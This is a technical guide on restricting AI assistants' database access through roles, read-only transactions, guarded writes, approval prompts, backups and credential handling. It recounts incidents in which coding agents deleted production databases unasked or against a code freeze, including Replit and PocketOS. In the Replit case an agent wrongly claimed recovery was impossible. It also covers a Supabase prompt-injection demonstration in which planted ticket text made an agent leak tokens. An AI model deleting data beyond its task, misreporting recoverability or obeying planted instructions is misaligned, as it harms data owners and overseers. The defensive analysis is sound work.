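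Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a lock that keeps a session read-only in Google's hosted version of PostgreSQL. The connector can request the lock while logging in, before the assistant sends any SQL, and nothing can make the session writable afterward. If the server is too old to support the lock, the login fails instead of opening a writable session. The lock also blocks many functions with side effects, including those that end other sessions, until an administrator allows them.

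SafeSession, an experimental PostgreSQL extension from pgEdge, applies a similar restriction to a list of roles. It checks the role that logged in, so switching to another role later does not remove the restriction. But superusers are exempt, so it would not restrict an assistant that logs in as one.

### Roles without write privileges

A narrow role protects the data even if the assistant's query ends the transaction, because PostgreSQL checks the role's privileges on every statement. For the managers' assistant, the shop's administrator could create one like this:

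```sql
CREATE ROLE manager_assistant LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO manager_assistant;
GRANT SELECT ON shop.orders, shop.products TO manager_assistant;
```

The second line lets the role use the schema, a named group of tables, and the third lets it read two of those tables. The role cannot change either table, and it cannot read the customers table.

The administrator also has to check what the role can do indirectly. The role gains privileges from any other role it belongs to and from PUBLIC, PostgreSQL's name for all roles together. Functions are easier to overlook. By default, a PostgreSQL function runs with its caller's privileges, but its developer can make it run with its owner's. Every role can call a new function unless someone withdraws that permission. If the shop's website marks orders as refunded with a function that runs with its owner's privileges, an assistant that can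 only read the orders table could still change an order by calling that function in a SELECT.

A read-only transaction would stop that change, because PostgreSQL refuses the write no matter whose privileges the function uses. The transaction therefore blocks writes by functions the administrator overlooked, while the role still prevents direct writes if a query escapes the transaction. AWS recommends using both for read-only use cases.

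### Read replicas

A read replica is a copy of a database that continually receives changes from the original, called the primary. Companies use replicas to spread out their workload and to have a second server ready if the primary fails. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* states that every connection to a replica is strictly read-only and that no SQL command can change this. If an assistant ended its transaction on a replica, the next one would also be read-only.

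Replicas also protect the primary from heavy queries. If the shop kept its live orders in PostgreSQL and connected the assistant to a replica, the self-join of a million customers would slow the replica while the checkout kept working. The assistant could still read everything its role allows, because the replica holds the same data.

The protection works only if the assistant cannot reach the primary. A PostgreSQL replica copies the primary's roles and passwords as well as its tables, so the shop's shared password would work on both servers. Anyone who obtained it could log in to the primary as the owner of the tables. Network rules can block the connector from the primary, and a role with few privileges limits the damage if those rules fail. The role also matters after a failover, when the replica becomes the primary, because open sessions stay connected and can then start transactions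 that write.

Replicas have disadvantages for an assistant. Changes take time to arrive, so a manager who asks about an order placed moments ago may be told it doesn't exist. PostgreSQL may also cancel a long query on the replica if it conflicts with a change from the primary, such as the removal of old row versions. The query may succeed on a second attempt, but an agent could get stuck retrying it. An administrator can prevent most of these cancellations by having the primary keep old row versions longer, which makes its tables larger.

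A replica doesn't replace a backup. If someone drops a table on the primary, PostgreSQL drops it on the replica too.

### What read-only access still allows

Read-only access does not stop bulk scans or expensive queries, because both can be ordinary SELECT statements. The shop still needs narrower permissions, row-level security or a row budget to limit bulk scans, and timeouts and byte caps to limit expensive queries.

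Functions with side effects are a less obvious risk. PostgreSQL's definition of a read-only transaction allows some writes to disk, and some functions act on things other than database tables. The table shows what a SELECT could still do under each of PostgreSQL's own controls. Its transaction and replica columns assume that the connector logs in with a powerful role.

| What a SELECT tries to do | Read-only transaction | Narrow role | Replica |
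|---|---|---|---|
| Change a table through a function with the caller's privileges | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Change a table through a function with its owner's privileges | Refused | Allowed if the role can call the function | Refused |
| End another user's session | Allowed | Usually refused | Allowed, but only on the replica |
| Read a file on the server | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Change data in another database through a link | Allowed | Depends on access to the link | Allowed |
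| Change its own session's settings | Mostly allowed | Mostly allowed | Mostly allowed |

Even a settings change can affect everyone who shares the database connection. Datadog showed that a user of Anthropic's server could set the statement timeout so low that other people's queries on that connection failed. Closing or resetting the connection after each call would have prevented this, but a narrow role would not.

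### How much the database should enforce

AWS calls a role with only the necessary privileges "the strongest control" against the flaw in its own connector, because the database enforces the limit regardless of what SQL it receives. The table tests this advice on the other reported flaws by comparing what an attacker could have done if each connector had used its own narrow role, with no access to functions that write on the role's behalf.

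| Connector | What failed | What a narrow role would have prevented | What would have remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reference server | Read-only transaction | Changing or deleting tables | Disrupting other queries on the shared connection |
| ExecuteAutomation | Check for SELECT at the start | Changing tables or ending other accounts' sessions | Ending the connector's own sessions |
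| AWS Labs | List of forbidden words | Changing tables or running programs on the server | Changing the session's settings |
| Postgres MCP Pro | Parser with an allowlist | Reading files on the server | Reading any data open to the role |
| pgAdmin's assistant | Read-only transaction, then a parser | Changing tables or running programs on the server | Changing the session's settings |

In every case, a read-only role would have prevented the most serious damage. Such a role is harder to use with pgAdmin, because its assistant runs queries with the user's own role. The user is often an administrator who needs extensive privileges for other work, so the connector's own checks matter more there.

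This comparison probably favours roles too much. Researchers look for flaws in published connectors, where one mistake affects thousands of users and receives a CVE number, but a company that gives its assistant too powerful a role makes a mistake that no public catalogue records. The shop made this mistake when its developer connected the assistant as the owner of the tables. Arye's complaint that roles are cumbersome suggests that other developers take the same shortcut.

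Databases also have flaws. *12-Year-Old PostgreSQL Vulnerability Enables Database, Server Takeover* (Arghire, 2026) describes one that let an account with low-level replication access become a superuser and run code. A reporting assistant doesn't need replication access, so a properly narrow role would not have had the permission this attack required. *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November PostgreSQL's developers fixed another 52 vulnerabilities, some of which allowed attackers to run code. A company therefore can't rely on a role unless it also keeps the database up to date.

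Checks in the connector are still useful as a second layer. They can block functions that the role should not have been able to call, and return an error message that explains the refusal and helps the model write a better query. They can also record which user and task a refused query came from, whereas PostgreSQL's log normally shows only the role, which is the same for every manager. AWS recommends keeping its list of forbidden words alongside the narrow role for this kind of layered protection.

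These reports show that someone found a way past a control, but they don't give the share of harmful queries the control had stopped or the number of attackers who used the flaw before it was fixed. The article on AWS's patch, for example, doesn't claim that anyone exploited the flaw. Postgres MCP Pro's flaw scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity and pgAdmin's scored 9.4, but these scores rate how easy an attack would be and how much harm it could do, not how often attacks happen.

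The shop can easily combine the controls for the managers' assistant, which needs the narrow role, a read-only transaction that accepts one prepared statement at a time, and a fresh connection for each call. The support chat needs a different arrangement because customers have good reasons to ask it to change a delivery address or cancel an order.

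## Controls on writes and deletions

An assistant that handles address changes and cancellations needs some write access, so the shop has to limit how much one wrong write can change and keep a way to undo it. In the examples below, the shop keeps its live orders in PostgreSQL, and 40,000 of them are waiting to ship.

### A guarded update

Suppose a customer asks to cancel order 5821, and the assistant writes an UPDATE without its condition:

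```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
```

Sent on its own, this statement cancels all 40,000 orders, and PostgreSQL commits the change as soon as it finishes. In a guarded update, the connector runs the statement inside a transaction and checks the result before committing:

1. The connector opens a transaction with BEGIN.
2. It runs the assistant's statement. Until the transaction commits, everyone else still sees the old data.
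3. It reads the number of affected rows, which PostgreSQL returns as "UPDATE 40000", and compares it with the declared maximum for this kind of request, which is one.
4. Because 40,000 is more than one, it sends ROLLBACK. Every order keeps its old status, and the assistant receives an error that gives both numbers.
5. If the assistant tries again with `WHERE order_number = 5821`, the count is one. The connector then shows the difference: order 5821 was "paid" and would become "cancelled". Since version 18, PostgreSQL can return the old and new values of each changed row.
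6. If the customer confirms, the connector sends COMMIT. Otherwise it sends ROLLBACK.

The maximum, like a byte cap, must come from the connector's settings and not from the model. The connector must also accept only one prepared statement at a time, as with a read-only transaction, so that the assistant cannot send its own COMMIT.

A simpler check refuses any UPDATE or DELETE that has no WHERE clause. Prisma, whose software connects applications to databases, offers this check in version 8 (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). It would stop the first statement above before the database started running it. But a statement with `WHERE order_number > 0` passes the check and still matches every order. Checking the row count catches both statements.

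A row-count check can also miss harmful changes. If the assistant cancels order 5812 instead of 5821, the count is still one. PostgreSQL counts only rows in the table that the statement names, so if deleting a customer automatically deletes that customer's orders, the count is one however many orders are deleted. DROP TABLE and TRUNCATE, which empties a table, return no row count, so the assistant's role should not be allowed to run them. An agent in a loop could cancel all 40,000 orders one at a time, and each cancellation would pass the check. A limit of, say, three cancellations per customer per day would stop that.

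Waiting for confirmation also keeps the changed rows locked, because PostgreSQL holds the locks until the transaction ends. For a single order, the connector can set a short time limit on the wait. For a larger change that a manager has to approve, it should record the difference and roll back immediately. After approval, it can run the statement again and commit only if the difference is the same.

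### Typed write tools

A typed write tool is a fixed statement whose inputs each have a set type, such as a number or a date. The shop's cancellation tool could contain this SQL:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE order_number = $1
  AND customer_number = $2
  AND status = 'paid'
```

The model supplies only the order number. The customer number comes from the signed login token, as it does in get_my_orders. Order numbers are unique, so the statement can change at most one row. If the order has already shipped or belongs to someone else, the statement changes nothing, and the connector should report this so the assistant doesn't tell the customer the cancellation worked. The connector's role needs update permission on the status column only.

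Changing an address is harder to restrict, because the new value is free text. An instruction planted in a delivery note could supply a thief's address, and the update would still change one row for the right customer. The website can reduce this risk by showing the new address outside the chat, with a button that only the customer can press.

### Soft deletion

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as drafts, dry runs and deletion to a recycle bin. The database equivalent of a recycle bin is soft deletion, in which the tool marks a row as deleted but leaves it in the table. The assistant's role has no DELETE privilege. A job under another account removes marked rows after perhaps 30 days. Until then, staff can restore a row by clearing the mark.

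Every query then has to exclude the marked rows. An assistant that writes its own SQL may omit this filter and count deleted orders in the month's sales. The shop can prevent this by letting the assistant read only a view that excludes those rows. Soft deletion also doesn't preserve values that an UPDATE overwrites, such as the customer's old address. To keep those values, the database can copy each old row into a history table that the assistant cannot change.

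### Branches and staging copies

Some tasks require a migration, which is a change to the database's structure, such as adding a column or splitting a table. A fixed tool cannot cover every migration, and a mistake can destroy a whole column. The assistant can first make the change on a staging copy, which is a separate database with its own copy of the data, or on a branch, which shares the original's stored data and saves only the differences. Someone then reviews the result before other software applies the change to the live, or production, database.

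Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs applications, now lets the agent edit a development database but not the production one. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the application on a migrated copy of production, and applies the changes after the user approves them. Data can still be lost at this point, because Replit drops a renamed column's data if the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked.

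Prisma 8 adds two checks that need no copy. It stores a marker in each database recording its schema version, and a migration runs only if the database is at the migration's exact starting version. When an update to a development database would destroy data, an automated run stops and lists the columns and tables that would be lost. Accepting that list permits only those losses, whereas the older "force" options permitted any loss.

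A staging copy, like a read replica, needs the same read limits as the original. It protects production only if the assistant cannot connect to production.

### How often people catch a bad action

One safeguard is to have a person approve each write, and several recent studies measured how well this works. The largest, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), tested users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask the user before running most commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, gave them a coding task, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

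Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what the prompt should show. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless but completed something the user had forbidden, such as sending an auditor a file that earlier steps had filled with confidential rows. One group saw an ordinary prompt with a short description. A second group also saw the exact inputs, and a third saw the inputs, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The last group saw the same facts as the third, plus a sentence above the buttons stating their combined consequence.

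In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task.

| Study | What people saw | Harmful or excessive actions among those shown | Caught | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
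| Anthropic | Ordinary prompt | One per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Yan | Plain description of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Exact inputs | 6 of 12 | 57% | 10% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Inputs, instructions and log | 6 of 12 | 68% | 13% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Combined consequence | 6 of 12 | 76% | 14% |

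Much of the gap between Anthropic's figure and the others probably comes from how often the requests contained a problem. People who find a problem in every second request keep looking for one, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Everyday use of a database assistant is closer to Anthropic's test. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so owners of real data might be more careful.

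Better information helped in Hossain and colleagues' study, but it slowed people down and led them to refuse more of the legitimate requests. The median decision took 33 seconds when people saw the consequence and 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt. The advantage of stating the consequence over showing the plain log is uncertain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

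Some people in Yan's study may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the agent offered to buy, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake. The case closest to a database deletion is the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet that nobody had asked the agent to delete. Of the 34 people who had to approve or reject each action individually, 12 (35%) allowed it.

Yan also tested standing rules, in which people decided beforehand whether actions such as deleting or spending were always allowed, never allowed or allowed only after the agent asked. These rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than individual approval. People chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the agent asked. They may have approved these because they felt the rule had already protected them, but Yan's study was not designed to separate this explanation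 from others.

Usage data also suggest that people approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic's users approve 97% of the prompts for individual commands but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because most commands are harmless and people may reject a plan just because they prefer another. Still, they suggest that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than trust.

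Many users also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some had both problems). For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py does not show what the script will do.

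Anthropic now uses a second model to check each command in place of most approval prompts. In the test with 1,053 testers, the model blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught six that the model missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result and published no false-block rate for the test. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

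Even careful reviewers can miss an error that leaves no visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident whether or not they were likely to find the defect.

This suggests that the shop should use few approval prompts and that each should describe the result of the change. "Cancel 40,000 orders" is much easier to judge than an UPDATE statement with a missing line. The prompt could also state whether staff can undo the change, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. The connector should apply the row limit before showing a prompt, so that a tired manager can't approve a change of that size in the support chat.

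### AskDB and kRAIG

*AskDB* (Phan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers questions and carries out database administration. The assistant classifies a request as high-risk if the request would change data or read a large or sensitive table, or if it leaves important details open, as "clean up old logs" does. Before carrying out a high-risk request, the assistant has to present a plan with warnings and wait for the user to type something like "yes". DROP and TRUNCATE need a second confirmation.

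No published test has exposed these confirmations to a real failure. In Phan and colleagues' evaluation, a simulated user answered every confirmation with a standard approval such as "yes, proceed". The assistant answered 89.8% of 98 benchmark questions correctly, but that figure does not measure whether a person would have stopped a harmful plan. The language model also classifies which requests are high-risk, so a model error or planted text could let a deletion through without confirmation. AskDB already has separate tools for reading and changing data, so its software could require confirmation for every call to the second tool, however the model classified the request.

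kRAIG, which Siva, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *kRAIG*, developed at Cisco, writes data pipelines, programs that copy data from one system to another and transform it on the way. Before a pipeline runs, a language model inspects it for DROP TABLE, bulk deletions and similar operations, and the system either rejects the pipeline or removes the dangerous part. For high-risk operations, kRAIG can use only a fixed set of tools with read-only access or limited writes. Its pipelines usually also compare the number of rows they inserted with the number they extracted, which catches missing rows but not wrong values.

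Siva and colleagues also did not measure how many destructive pipelines the validation stage caught or missed, or how many safe ones it wrongly rejected. They report only whether pipelines ran and produced the right data, with success on 75% of extraction and loading and 25% of transformations in eight benchmark tasks. Automatically removing the dangerous part of a pipeline is also risky, because the rest may run without errors but do something other than what the user asked for.

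### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted the production database. According to SaaStr's account, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but only the agent's prompt enforced the freeze. Lemkin had not realised that the preview, development and production versions of the application all used the same database.

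The missing control was a separate production database that the agent could not change. According to Fortune, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating production databases automatically.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and confirmed in a 19 July post that it had worked, as reported in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation had already explained that a rollback reverts database changes. After an accident, people should therefore check the recovery options themselves before accepting the agent's account.

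Some retellings are wrong about the outcome. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* describes permanent data loss and data made up to hide the deletion. In fact, Lemkin recovered the data. His complaint about fake data concerned earlier software bugs, and he listed a database of 4,000 fictional people as a separate error.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

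Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club, gives a detailed account of losing a production database in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on the blog alexeyondata. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources and lists them in a state file. Claude had advised keeping a new website separate from the course platform, but Grigorev put both in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

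The state file was still on an old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied over the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this was cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev found this logical and let the command run, which deleted the database, the network and the servers.

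Human review failed here even though Grigorev was experienced and watching. The message included the command and a sensible reason, but omitted the crucial fact that the list of things to delete had changed. A prompt that named the production database among them might have prevented the accident. So might deletion protection, a cloud setting that someone has to switch off before deleting a database.

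The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. AWS, which hosted the platform, found a snapshot that was not visible in Grigorev's account and restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) lists the 2.5 years of data as lost, but Grigorev says AWS restored everything.

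### A production database taken for a test one, July 2026

The third accident took about ten minutes. A developer had connected Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, to a personal website's live database and let it repair the database's structure on its own. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, which reproduces part of the developer's Reddit post, dates the accident to 28 July. A later retelling listed there places it in early August, but the Russian news site SecurityLab had already covered it on 30 July.

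The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. Older versions of Prisma do this by emptying a disposable "shadow" database without asking, then replaying past migrations in it. The agent gave the production database's address as the address of the shadow database. The reset affected all 22 tables, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Two tables disappeared completely because the old migrations did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

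The agent had unrestricted access to production, with no separate test database. Asking for approval might not have helped, because a command named "diff" sounds read-only. A row-count check in a connector would not have helped either, since the agent ran Prisma directly. A role that did not own the tables could not have dropped them, and the agent could not have made the mistake without the production password.

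Madden, writing for Prisma two days later, blames the tools more than the agents. Madden notes that when older tools refused a destructive command, they often named the option that would override the refusal, such as `--force`. An agent trying to complete its task can add that option, so a confirmation that the agent can give itself does not show that a human approved the command. Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no reset command.

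### Backups that the assistant cannot delete

A backup protects against an assistant only if the assistant's account cannot delete it. At DataTalks.Club, a single command run under one account deleted both the database and its snapshots. The shop should keep at least one copy in a separate cloud account that neither the assistant nor its connector can log in to, with a rule that prevents anyone from deleting a copy before a set date.

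After the accident, Grigorev added backups that Terraform does not manage and turned on versioning for the stored files, which keeps the earlier version when someone deletes or overwrites one. An automated job now restores the latest backup to a new database every night and runs a simple query on it, which shows that the backup works and leaves a recent copy ready to use. Grigorev also enabled deletion protection, but points out that anyone with enough access can switch it off from the command line, so it prevents accidents better than attacks.

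Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose most of a day's data. If the shop backs up at 2 a.m. and the assistant drops the orders table at 11 p.m., the backup is missing 21 hours of orders. PostgreSQL can reduce this loss by continuously archiving its log of changes, which lets an administrator restore the database to a moment just before the mistake.

Full backups are much less useful for a small error that someone notices late. If the assistant changed 200 addresses three weeks ago, restoring the whole database would discard three weeks of orders. Staff would have to restore a copy beside the live database and pick out the old addresses, or take them from the history table. Neither method recovers parcels already sent to the wrong address.

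## Keeping credentials out of the assistant's reach

In the accident of July 2026, the agent could reset the production database only because it had the production password. A password is one kind of secret, a piece of text that lets whoever holds it log in. Others are keys and access tokens, which programs present in place of a password. (Access tokens have nothing to do with the tokens in which a model reads text.)

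An assistant can answer questions about a database without seeing any credentials, because only the connector has to log in and the model needs only the rows it returns. Credentials are exposed to the model because developers keep them in files, messages and tables that the assistant can read.

### Where a secret can sit

The table lists seven places to check. A vault is a service that stores secrets and gives them only to programs that prove their identity.

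| Place | How the secret leaks | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Connector's configuration file | The assistant opens the file, or a developer publishes it with the code | A reference to a vault in place of the secret |
| Source code | Anyone with a copy of the code, including old versions, can read it | A scan before each commit, and revocation of anything already committed |
| Environment variables | A command that the assistant runs prints them | A separate machine or operating system account for the connector |
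| Model's context | The model repeats the secret or passes it to another tool | Removing secrets from text before the model receives it |
| Error messages | A failed login returns the full connection details | A general message for every connection error |
| Logs | The host saves the whole conversation, or the database records a command that sets a password | Redaction before writing, and restricted access |
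| Rows of the database | A query returns a stored token | A role that cannot read the table |

Many connectors start from a configuration file on the developer's computer. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from a company that sells secret scanning, blames official setup guides for part of the problem, because guides for popular connectors put keys directly in this file and examples for PostgreSQL connectors include the full username and password. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) warns that reading stored credentials takes only ordinary file access, which a coding agent normally has.

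Developers often move the password to an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This keeps the password out of published code unless they set the variable in the same configuration file, as some of the guides do. A coding agent running under the same account can still read the password, because programs usually inherit these variables and one command prints them all. The shop's assistant is safer in this respect because it has no tool for running commands.

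Some people type a credential into the chat so that the model can pass it to a connector. Trail of Bits found that one add-on, Superargs, supports this. The credential then goes to the model's provider, and the host may save it on disk with the rest of the conversation. A malicious connector could also steal it from the conversation history.

Detailed error messages about faulty SQL help the model repair the query, but it cannot repair a failed login, so a login error doesn't need to show it the server's address or the password. When a login fails, the connector can return "The database is unavailable (reference 4417)" and write the details to a log that only staff can open.

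### Secrets in MCP configuration files

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub during 2025. It confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them.

The share that a thief could use is probably higher, because GitGuardian counted only secrets that an automatic check could confirm. For example, a check from the internet cannot reach a database behind a company's firewall, but someone already inside the network could log in. The 8.8% also does not measure how much harm each secret could do, since a working key for a web search service counts the same as a production database's password.

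GitGuardian's web summary puts PostgreSQL logins at 14%, but its text and chart differ on what that is a share of. In the text, it is 14% of all the secrets, which would be about 3,400 logins, some of them no longer working. In the chart, it is 14% of the working secrets, which would be about 300 logins. The lower number is the safer reading because the full report's list of the most common secrets also covers only working ones.

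The count leaves out private code, where companies are less careful. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories (projects' stored code and history) it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. A company's coding agent typically works in internal repositories.

### Stored tokens in the Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases and publishes a connector for them. In 2025, General Analysis showed that an assistant using this connector could expose secrets stored as ordinary rows. Willison (2025) summarises the demonstration in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. An attacker plants instructions in a support ticket. When a developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to list the latest tickets, the agent follows those instructions. It reads a private table of access tokens for other services and copies the contents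 into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

The attacker didn't need the database password because the connector used a privileged role, exempt from row-level security, that could read both the tickets and the tokens. Willison explains that such attacks combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Most need several connectors to provide all three, but this connector provided them all.

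Willison notes that read-only mode would have prevented the agent from leaking the tokens through the ticket, because it could not have written to it. The agent could still have read the tokens, though, so a second tool that sends email would have made a leak possible again.

Supabase's response, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), accepts that connecting an agent to a live production database without further safeguards can leak data. It denies that the connector bypasses row-level security but acknowledges that the connector ran with higher privileges in this case. Both statements can be true because the database enforced its rules, but those rules did not cover that role.

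Supabase also pointed out that nobody had reported a real customer leak through the connector. This is somewhat reassuring, but a victim might not notice one extra message in a support ticket.

Supabase had already tried to help the model resist such attacks by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, testing the warnings on weaker models, and experimenting with classifiers that look for dangerous text. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and advised developers never to connect agents to production data.

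Supabase repeats that advice in its documentation and also tells developers not to give the connector to their customers. For those who must use real data, it offers a read-only database user and a way to limit the connector to one project. Developers normally log in through a browser, so they don't have to create a token and store it in a file. In 2025 Supabase planned to offer narrower permissions, among other improvements, but a client application that a developer registers by hand still needs write access to every available category.

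The shop's support chat needs access to the production database because customers ask about real orders, but the shop can put stored tokens in a schema that no assistant's role may read. If the website needs a token later, for instance to book a courier, the shop can encrypt the token with a key kept outside the database. A query that reaches the table by mistake then returns the token only in encrypted form.

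### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, which makes reservation, payment and vehicle-record software for car rental companies, lost its production database after an agent found a token on a developer's computer. The two main accounts are *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, an employee of Railway, which hosted the database. They agree on most of the events.

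Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when a credential there failed to match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to delete the volume that held the production database with one request to Railway's API. PocketOS could no longer restore that volume's backups either. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

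PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars they had reserved, but the rental companies had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane had alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the delay seems to have come before they were in contact.

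The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, though published dates differ. Crane's post of Saturday 25 April says it happened the previous afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April and still lists significant data loss. Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, apparently counting from Crane's post.

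Leib dates the recovery to Sunday 26 April, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement with the date 27 April. Time zones may explain the difference, since a post made late on Sunday in the United States would be dated Monday in Europe.

#### Storage

PocketOS kept a token that worked on production in a file the agent could read. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes Crane accepting responsibility for this: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

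Files containing credentials are common. Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious program that spread through shared software packages in 2025, collected secrets from the machines it infected. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of these machines, 59% of which were build servers rather than personal computers. It found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so removing a token from one file would often leave about seven copies.

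#### Scope

The token's permissions went far beyond managing domains. Crane calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab disputes this and lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS had used the broadest type, which covers a whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear.

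Crane's claim is therefore too broad, but the complaint behind it is partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works but don't restrict it to managing domains. A staging-only token would have prevented the deletion. But a token limited to PocketOS's production environment, where its customers' web domains presumably were, might still have let the agent delete the production volume.

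Railway also offers OAuth, which lets a user grant an application specific permissions without giving it a password. This could allow narrower access, but OAuth is meant for applications made by other companies.

#### Confirmation

Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, with no confirmation and no way for the customer to undo it. A person deleting the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to restore it. Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) had announced this grace period in August, eight months earlier, but it did not cover deletions made through the API.

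Crane wants destructive requests to need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to the API, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. The delay suits automated jobs better because a script cannot answer a text message, and it also helps when a person approves the wrong deletion. However, someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours, which is almost certain when a business stops working but much less likely when an agent deletes an old archive.

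Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane says Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway held separate disaster backups at another site. Railway now also delays deleting customers' backups. PocketOS could not have used the disaster backups without Railway's help, which is one reason to keep a protected copy in another account.

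PocketOS had rules against destructive commands in the agent's prompt, but they failed. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and many news reports quoted the list. A model writes this kind of answer afterwards from the text of the conversation, so it is poor evidence of what caused the action.

Railway now recommends its own connector, which logs in through the browser, uses short-lived tokens and leaves no token on disk. But PocketOS's agent sent the request from the command line, not through a connector, and an agent could do the same with any old token still on the computer. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in saying that the connector's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

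### Brokered access

A broker logs in to the database on the assistant's behalf, so the assistant never holds the credential. The connector or the gateway can act as the broker if it runs where the assistant cannot read its files or memory. Suppose a manager asks the shop's assistant for sales in March:

1. The model calls the query tool with its SQL. The call contains no password.
2. The host attaches a signed record of the user, the agent and the task, which the model cannot change.
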